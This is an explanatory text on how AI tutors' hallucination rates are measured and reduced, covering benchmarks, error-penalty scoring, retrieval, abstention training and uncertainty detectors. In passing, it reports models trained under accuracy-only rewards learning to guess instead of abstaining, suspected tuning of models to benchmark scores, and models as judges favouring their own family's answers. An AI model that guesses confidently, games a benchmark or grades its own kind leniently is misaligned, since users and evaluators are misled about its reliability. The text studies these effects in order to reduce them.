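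Choosing the confidence threshold t requires judging how much harm a wrong answer does. A value of 0.9 suits a school that thinks one wrong explanation undoes the good of nine right ones. A calibrated tutor that answers only when it is at least 90% confident will usually be wrong in far fewer than 10% of its answers, so choosing 0.9 doesn't mean accepting a 10% error rate.

The rescoring is a little unfair to both models because their prompts didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which the prompt states how the test scores errors and abstentions. They tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty raised the average score of all four, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points,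 all four were so overconfident that they scored below zero even with the rule stated, which is worse than never answering.

The same experiment tested whether the scoring rule affects a developer's reasons to adopt a safeguard. The safeguard had each model answer every question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models (from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer interested only in accuracy would leave it out. Under open rubrics, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero is weaker evidence because the researchers changed the safeguard for that case to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

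Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts. The developer of an AI tutor can instead state one in the tutor's standing instructions and test the tutor with those instructions in place.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. At its launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero (Artificial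 Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without tools. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

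The remaining figures for Carbon and Fable 5.1 follow by arithmetic. If Carbon gets a share c right and a share w wrong, then c − w = 54% and w = 11% × (1 − c). Solving these gives c of about 59% and w of about 5%. Fable 5.1 must get 68% − 46%, or 22%, wrong.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, per right or wrong answer | 7% | 24% |
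| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Net score (penalty of 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Carbon would be the safer choice where a wrong answer does real damage. The two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 may be due to chance, because with 3,000 questions the margin of error on Fable's net score is about three points either way.

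Press reports on the two Gemini models disagree. Gemini 4 Argon has the lower hallucination rate, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score, which also rewards knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. *Google Gemini 4 Argon*, from the site's French edition, gives Argon a hallucination rate of 15%, presumably from the earlier set of questions.

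None of these rates applies directly to a tutor, because the questions are hard, the models can't look anything up, and there are no follow-up questions like those in HalluHard, a benchmark of longer conversations.

### How long an error-free run has to be

Even if a test turns up no errors, the true error rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

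(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n independent trials without an error, is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three.

For a tutor with a limit of 0.6%, a tester needs about 500 explanations without an error. But a tutor with a true error rate of 0.3%, well inside the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 500. A longer test can permit some errors. With n explanations, one error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n, so the tutor could still pass with one error in 800 explanations or two in 1,050. The tester has to fix the length and the number of permitted errors in advance, because almost any tutor will eventually pass if the test is restarted after every failure.

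A school that sets a separate limit for each topic has to check more explanations. To confirm an error rate of no more than 0.6% in each of 20 topics, it needs at least 10,000 explanations, or 500 per topic. Under the same rule, the vehicle that may overlook no more than one pedestrian in 45 million encounters has to complete 135 million encounters without a miss.

Trials that resemble one another provide less evidence about the error rate than independent trials. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If the hour contains 60 separate encounters with pedestrians and the perception software misses nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on failures per encounter. Counting every frame as an independent trial would give a misleading bound of less than 0.01%. The same problem arises if a tester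 writes 500 tutor questions by changing the numbers in 50 problems.

### Mistakes by the grader

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for grading mistakes. Large tests often use a language model to grade answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders make mistakes even in mathematics, sometimes marking long, incorrect answers as correct.

At low error rates, a grader's mistakes can outnumber the system's. If an AI tutor gets 60 of 10,000 explanations wrong, a grader that catches 90% of wrong explanations and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones would flag 54 wrong explanations and 199 correct ones. The tester would report an error rate of 2.5%, about four times the true rate of 0.6%.

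A formula can correct for this if the tester knows how good the grader is:

true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (2.5% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or about 0.6%. However, if the tester wrongly puts the false alarm rate at 1.5%, the formula gives about 1.2%, twice the true figure. Having people recheck all 253 flagged explanations is safer because it removes the false alarms, but the six errors that the grader missed remain among the nearly 10,000 explanations it passed. To estimate how many errors a grader misses, a tester can plant answers known to be wrong and count how many the grader flags.

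A model may also score answers from models in its own family too highly. For one of its tests, Artificial Analysis divides the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce this bias.

Human graders miss errors too. Tutors flagged five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 messages, a rate of 0.14% with a 95% upper bound of about 0.29%. If they overlooked half of the errors, both figures would double.

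### Leaked questions

A model that was trained on the test questions may recall the answers without being any more reliable on new questions. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping some questions private. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has a private set for detecting memorized answers.

Artificial Analysis published 600 of its original 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. If models had memorised the public questions, they should score higher on those. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the revised version, net scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly (0.991). This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, although an average over 86 models could hide an exception.

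A developer can tune a model to a familiar type of test even when the questions are private. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report in which two unnamed sources thought that Gemini 4 Argon might suffer from such tuning. The developer of an AI tutor can make the same mistake on a small scale by rewriting its instructions after each test until the failures disappear. A final set of questions, used only once, guards against this.

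### Results that expire

A fair test of one model may be a poor guide to its successor. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the set-ups behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to effect size across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth was left.

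By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted, and 6% had become stronger. Letter counting and invented references are among the expired weaknesses. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, but when Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented any. Hallucinations about niche subjects have weakened but not disappeared. One of the three effects that became stronger is models' tendency to prefer their own work when they act as judges, which is a good reason to use a different model as the grader.

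A developer can't assume its own model is free of a weakness because the analysis judged that weakness expired. The verdicts describe a trend across models, and Queen and Zou point out that an effect can remain strong in some of them. Famous weaknesses may also fade faster than obscure ones, because developers know to work on them. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Turner (2026) replies in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that months of review would probably have made the results outdated.

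Better models don't guarantee fewer errors in practice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. Errors can remain common even as models improve, because more people now write with language models and many don't use the newest ones. A school that runs a cheap or old model should test that model rather than rely on results for the latest one.

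A model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API endpoint (the address through which other software reaches a model) twice, two months apart, and found that the behaviour had completely reversed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that outside auditors can't tell when a model changes, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it. A school that rents its model should therefore record the version and date of each test, ask the provider for a fixed version if one is available, and repeat part of the test on a schedule, even if the provider hasn't announced a change.

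## Reducing errors at the source

If an AI tutor fails its test, its developer can try to reduce its errors before adding checks on its answers. Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination into training data, training, and inference, when the finished model answers questions. A company that trains its own model can work on all three, while a small firm that rents one mainly controls inference. The small firm can pick a better model, supply documents, reword the instructions, or let the model reason for longer.

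These methods for language models do little for a car's perception software, because no document records whether a child is in the road at a given moment.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. For a tutor that teaches from a set textbook, it usually works like this:

1. Software splits the textbook into passages of perhaps 200 words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
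2. When a pupil asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The software compares q with the vector d of every passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d)/(|q| × |d|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. The software puts the few closest passages into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
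4. The model writes its answer one token at a time as before, but the text it continues now includes the passages.

The model itself doesn't change, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* (Communications of the ACM). The developer can therefore correct a tutor by replacing a page, without retraining. In a common variant, the model searches the web, reads the results and searches again if they don't answer the question.

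### Where retrieval fails

The search may not find the right passage. A pupil who asks why a ball comes back down uses none of the terms in a chapter on gravitational acceleration, and the embedding model may not match the question to the chapter. The software may also have cut a proof in half, so the language model receives only the first part.

The passage can also be wrong. For example, a tutor that draws on an old astronomy book will teach that there are nine planets. Fan, Delsad and colleagues, whose benchmark HalluHard appears below, distinguish stale data and failed searches from hallucination, but a pupil taught from stale data is still misinformed.

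Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model may ignore it or add unsupported details. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the real paper behind the SimpleQA test but claimed that the test's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In Google tests described in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% at answering from a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%.

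Newer models can be much better at detecting when a document doesn't contain the answer. The industry analyst AIMultiple gave several models very long texts and asked 204 questions about figures that the texts left out. Claude Fable 5 never invented a figure, while the other models did, with GPT-5.5 doing so least often. By the rule of three, Fable 5's true rate of invented answers on such questions could be as high as 1.5%. The test also doesn't measure how often it adds invented details when the text does contain the answer.

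Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the search finds the right passage for 900 of 1,000 questions. In 9 of those cases the passage itself is wrong, and in 27 others the model doesn't follow a correct passage. For the remaining 100 questions, the model abstains half the time and otherwise answers from memory, getting 25 right and 25 wrong. The tutor then makes 61 errors, a rate of about 6%, or ten times the 0.6% limit worked out earlier. If it abstained whenever the search failed, it would make 36 errors but give 25 fewer right answers.

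A developer can find the step that causes errors by saving the fetched passages with each answer, then rerunning the failures with the correct passage inserted by hand. Errors that disappear came from the search or the documents, and the rest came from the model.

### HalluHard

Web search has made older tests of factual accuracy too easy. GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines (250 each) and coding (200). Many are deliberately obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. A second language model reads each conversation and adds two follow-up questions. Every prompt tells the model under test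 to cite sources for its factual claims.

Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the three non-coding fields and sampled up to five claims from every response, for at most 1,500 claims per field. An automated judge built on GPT-5-mini searched for evidence in up to five rounds, opening full texts and PDFs where necessary, then checked whether the cited reference exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. Coding answers seldom cite anything, so the judge checked all 600 in full and failed any that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

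The judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 97% of the references and 88% of the verdicts about content in a sample of more than 120 claims. The annotators agreed with each other on about 93% of both. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
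|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5. That reduction is larger than the one from replacing Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5 (79.5% without search), with Opus 4.5 (60.0% without search). Search seems to have slightly increased the rate for Opus on coding and for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

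The research questions show what search does and doesn't fix:

| Research questions | Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False references | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Claims unsupported by their source | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* concludes that unsupported claims fell much less than false references. This fits GPT-5.2-thinking better than Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-thinking's false references fell by 77% and its unsupported claims by only 30%. For Opus 4.5, the reductions were 82% and 65%, and unsupported claims actually fell further in percentage points. Unsupported claims are also harder to spot than false references, because a student who follows the link finds a real paper and has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

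Fan and colleagues blame part of the problem on file formats. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between them. A tutor's developer can avoid the PDF problem by converting the textbook to plain text in advance.

A true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and pupils rarely ask about papers with a dozen citations, so these rates don't mean that Opus 4.5 with search is wrong about 30% of what it tells people. Both models have since had several successors. Comparing the rates with and without search is more useful to a developer than either rate alone.

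HalluHard also shows errors spreading through a conversation. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In coding the rate fell, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. An AI tutor might therefore hallucinate less if it fetched new passages for every question and began a new conversation for every topic.

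### Training a model to abstain

When no document contains the answer, the model has to abstain or guess. Developers can teach it to abstain by example. They ask the model several thousand questions, perhaps ten times each, and then train it on examples that give the correct answer to the questions it usually got right and "I don't know" to those it usually got wrong.

The training examples have to fit what the particular model has already learned. If an expert writes correct answers that the model couldn't have given, training on them may teach it to make claims it has no basis for. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and others in which training on human-labelled data made models less factual because the data contained information that was new to them.

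Reinforcement learning can then refine the behaviour. The model answers each question many times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For example, the model's guesses on a question might be right 30% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining scores 0, so training teaches the model to stop saying "I don't know". If an error loses 1 point, as under the penalty formula from the previous section, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points and training favours abstention. However, training can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives, which is one reason to start with examples.

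Song and others (2025), also cited in HalluHard, warn that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. The wrong reward may be the cause.

Abstention costs some useful answers. Imagine a tutor that faces 1,000 questions: 800 that it gets right 99% of the time, 100 at 70% and 100 at 20%. If it can tell the three groups apart, it has these options:

| The tutor abstains on | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
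|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 882 | 118 | 0 |
| The hardest 100 | 862 | 38 | 100 |
| The hardest 200 | 792 | 8 | 200 |

The first 100 abstentions avoid 80 errors and lose 20 correct answers, but the next 100 avoid only 30 errors and lose 70 correct answers. After all 200 abstentions, the tutor's error rate is still 0.8%, just above the 0.6% limit.

Results for two successive Google models suggest that a model can give far fewer wrong answers with very little loss of accuracy. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark in early 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The net score is the accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so that share fell from 40% to 22%. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% on the same benchmark and gave wrong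 answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right, which is about 37% of all questions.

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Wrong | 40% | 22% | 37% |
| Abstained or partly right | 4% | 23% | 6% |

Between the two Gemini versions, the error rate fell by 18 points, while accuracy fell by only one. This isn't a controlled experiment on abstention training, since Google may have changed many other things. But the newer version didn't reduce errors by answering more questions correctly, and GPT-5.5, which answered slightly more correctly than either version, made 15 more errors per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

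A model may abstain well on one kind of question but not on another. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure painting leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but too few for a correct answer. A developer who tests abstention only with made-up names, like the invented species mentioned earlier, will probably overestimate how well the model abstains, so the test should also include obscure real facts.

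### What instructions can do

Changing the prompt is the cheapest option, and it can greatly affect how often a model guesses. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, urging GPT-5-mini to guess added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions. A developer who writes "always give the pupil an answer" into a tutor's instructions risks the same result.

The opposite instruction, to answer only when confident, works less well if the model's confidence estimates are inaccurate, as they were for all four models in the open-rubric tests.

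Instructions also can't supply missing knowledge. Every prompt in HalluHard asked for citations, and without web search more than a third of Opus 4.5's claims on the research questions came with a false reference. Asking a model for sources it can't look up encourages it to invent them. When the textbook is in the prompt, it makes more sense to tell a tutor to answer from the supplied passages, name the page, and refer the pupil to a teacher if the passages don't cover the question. This still depends on how well the model follows instructions, which Fan and colleagues consider a separate ability from knowing what is true.

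### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps most when the model can work out the answer, as with counting the letters in a word. Reasoning cannot produce a stranger's birthday, although it may help the model detect that it lacks the information.

In HalluHard, reasoning reduced GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%) and was worse at coding. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks what models claim about artificial grid worlds, tested two Claude models with and without what appears to be a thinking mode. On its hardest tasks, this mode lowered Opus 4.6's rate from 19.5% to 17.8% and Sonnet 4.6's from 20.0% to 17.9%, but Sonnet did worse with it on four of the twelve tasks. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning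 model, had the lowest rate at 15.5%, while the newer GPT-5.5 came third with 17.1%.

More reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more claims in them. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on the legal questions and recorded how many claims their judge could extract. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of hallucinated claims:

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
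|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | about 590 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | about 490 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | about 380 |
| Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | about 550 |
| Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | about 620 |
| Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | about 650 |

For GPT-5.2, turning on reasoning removed many errors, but medium effort was worse than low effort. For Opus 4.5, more effort barely changed the hallucination rate but added about 100 hallucinated claims. The true increase may be larger because the count included at most five claims per answer. A pupil who reads the whole answer sees all of these errors, so a developer who increases reasoning effort should also limit answer length and count errors per explanation.

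The effect of reasoning on abstention also varies. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and others in which reasoning made models abstain less. On Fan and colleagues' own short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Because the effect differs between models, developers have to test it on the model they are using.

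### Choosing what to change

The quickest way to choose is to read a hundred or so of the tutor's wrong answers and sort them by cause.

| What went wrong | What to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacked a fact that the textbook contains | Retrieval | Building and maintaining the collection |
| The search fetched the wrong passage | Different passage lengths or a better embedding model | Developer time |
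| The model strayed from a correct passage | Stricter instructions, then a different model | Shorter answers, or a higher price |
| The model guessed at something no source covers | Permission to abstain, then training | Right answers lost |
| The model slipped in a calculation | More reasoning, or a calculator | Slower answers |

The combined effect of two methods can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose retrieval alone removes 50% of a tutor's errors and longer reasoning alone removes 30%. If they act independently, the two together remove 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%. If reasoning only fixes errors that retrieval would have fixed anyway, the total stays at 50%, and longer reasoning slows the tutor's answers without removing any more errors. A developer can measure the combined effect by testing the tutor on the same questions with each change alone and then with both, recording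 correct answers and abstentions as well as errors.

Switching to a better model is often the simplest change. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Scores on other benchmarks don't reliably predict this rate, though. The Decoder points out that the open models Kimi-K2-thinking (80.1%) and GLM-4.7-thinking (77.1%) did badly on HalluHard despite rivalling the leading models elsewhere, and suspects that their makers had optimised them for benchmark scores. A school considering a cheap open model can test it on its own pupils' questions.

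## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

Retrieval, training and better instructions leave some errors in a tutor's answers, and a detector can flag some of those before a pupil reads them. The model's behaviour often reveals an error. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when it didn't know a birthday, whereas a model that knows the capital of France will name Paris every time. Several detectors measure this kind of uncertainty without consulting a textbook or the web. The simplest need only the model's text, while others need the probabilities it assigns to tokens or the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

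### What AUROC measures

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score, meaning it is rated more suspect, than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

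The abbreviation stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. Because AUROC covers every threshold at once, it doesn't show how many errors a detector will catch at the one threshold a school chooses. For a rough guide, suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the school accepts false alarms on 10% of right answers:

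| AUROC | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 70% |

Real scores are rarely this tidy, but the table shows how little an AUROC of 60% or 70% is worth in practice.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

A developer who has access only to a model's text can ask the model how confident it is. This works poorly, at least with small models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia to computer code, using answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 61%.

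SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, compares several answers to the same question. One common version works like this:

1. The model answers the question as usual. This is the answer that the pupil would see.
2. The software asks the same question several more times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. It splits the first answer into sentences. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts each sentence.
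4. The software averages these probabilities for each sentence and takes the highest average as the score of the whole answer.

Suppose an AI tutor writes two sentences about a treaty, one naming the countries that signed it and one giving an invented date. The tutor then generates five more answers, and the entailment model estimates the probability that each one contradicts each original sentence. All five name the same countries, so the first sentence's probabilities average 0.05. Their dates vary, and the second sentence's probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. These average 0.7, which becomes the score for the whole answer. Developers can apply the same check to a model that describes road images.

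SelfCheckGPT needs much more computation because it relies on extra answers. Li and colleagues generated five per question, and other researchers have used 10 to 20. On the smallest of the four models, SelfCheckGPT took about 441 seconds to check 100 questions, compared with 4.5 seconds for a detector that reads the token probabilities of the first answer. An AI tutor can request the extra answers in parallel to save the pupil time, but the developer still has to pay for them.

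SelfCheckGPT did best on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, where its AUROC ranged from 83% to 92% across the four models. On TheoremQA, whose science and mathematics problems require long solutions, its AUROC ranged from 50% to 56%. A version of SelfCheckGPT that measures sentence similarity instead of looking for contradictions reached 59% to 74% on the same problems. The method of comparing answers can therefore matter as much as the number of answers collected.

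Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and others described in *Nature* in 2024, also starts by sampling several answers, but it measures how widely their meanings are spread. "Paris" and "It's Paris" use different words but express no disagreement. The software therefore puts two answers in the same group if an entailment model finds that each implies the other. "In Paris" implies "in France" but not the reverse, so those two go in separate groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

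H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a pupil asks when a king died. Of ten sampled answers, seven give 1547, two give 1553 and one gives 1558. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It can range from 0, if all ten answers agree, to ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which requires access to token probabilities as well as text.

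The entropy describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the pupil sees 1547 or 1558. SelfCheckGPT would give 1558 a much higher score, since the other answers contradict it. A developer who uses semantic entropy should therefore show the pupil an answer from the largest group.

Semantic entropy needs about as much computation as SelfCheckGPT, but its AUROC was lower for all four models. It scored 71% to 79% on TriviaQA but only 50% to 55%, about the same as guessing, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is probably because two correct solutions written out in full seldom imply each other line by line, so the software may put them in different groups. Li and colleagues also took only five samples and used a substitute entailment model because the usual one wouldn't run on their system, so their result may understate how well the original method works.

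### Reading the token probabilities

Extra answers are unnecessary if the developer can see how probable the model found each token as it wrote. The standard summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)/T)

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the T tokens in the answer. A higher perplexity means that the model assigned lower probabilities to its own tokens. Perplexity takes almost no computation, yet it had a higher average AUROC than SelfCheckGPT for three of the four models.

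However, an average can hide the one token that matters. For example, every token in one ten-token answer might have a probability of 80%. In another, nine tokens might have a probability of 98% and the tenth, a year, only 13%. Both answers have a perplexity of 1.25, but only the second contains an obvious guess.

The detector HALT keeps the whole sequence. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, describe four steps:

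1. For each token, the software records the log-probability of the word that the model chose and of the 19 leading alternatives.
2. It adds five further measurements, such as how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives and how sharply the model's certainty has changed since the previous token.
3. A small neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, because a suspicious pattern may become recognisable only in hindsight.
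4. The network averages its output over the 15% of tokens where its response is strongest and converts the result into a probability that the answer is wrong.

HALT needs no extra answers, and its network has only 5 million parameters, but it does need training. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses. They tested it on a collection of existing datasets and reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 for wrong answers with the F1 for right ones. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). HALT scored 67%, while random guessing in proportion to the shares of right and wrong answers scored 51%. The best method that reduced each sequence to summary statistics scored 48%, so the full sequence carries information that a summary loses. HALT's AUROC on the collection was 72%. Predicting errors from answer length gave 56%, so the network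 is unlikely to have merely learned to flag long answers.

The responses in that collection came from many sources, so Shapiro and colleagues fed them through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probabilities that this model would have assigned. They also tested HALT on the model's own answers to questions about a passage (SQuAD), its replies in conversations about a passage (CoQA) and its one-sentence news summaries (XSum). The other two rows repeat figures that Bazarova and others had published, so the comparison is approximate:

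| AUROC | Extra answers | SQuAD | CoQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | None | 90% | 65% | 59% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 | 65% | 91% | 68% |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 55% | 78% | 47% |

HALT and SelfCheckGPT fail on different tasks, so the cheaper detector isn't simply a worse version of the expensive one.

Each version of HALT works only with the model it was trained for. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 67% to 54%, close to random guessing. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor, but the developer must repeat it whenever the tutor's model changes, and a provider may change a rented model without notice. The developer also needs a provider that reveals token probabilities.

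Token probabilities can also detect errors better than a model's stated confidence. In self-evaluation, the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to "false". This requires one short extra call. Li and colleagues measured an average AUROC of about 70% across the four models, nine points higher than for stated confidence.

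### Probing the model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. These numbers, known as activations, may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for them:

1. The developer collects answers from the model and has graders mark each one right or wrong.
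2. The software runs the model on each question and answer and saves the activations from a chosen layer, often those for the last token.
3. Training adjusts the classifier until it predicts the marks from the activations as well as it can.
4. When the tutor is in use, the classifier reads the activations that the model computes anyway and estimates the probability that the new answer is wrong.

A probe adds no model calls. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) report in *When Answers Stray from Questions* that running their probe takes under 2% of the resources needed to generate the answer. Probes can also be accurate. On TriviaQA, theirs reached an AUROC of 90% to 92% across four models, compared with 83% to 87% for an older probe called SAPLMA.

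Those results come from probes that had trained on questions like the ones in the test. Yao and colleagues also trained probes on general-knowledge questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table compares the results with those of SINdex, a relative of semantic entropy that samples ten answers and needs no training:

| AUROC on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | New probe, trained on general questions | SINdex, untrained |
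|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.7% | 59.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
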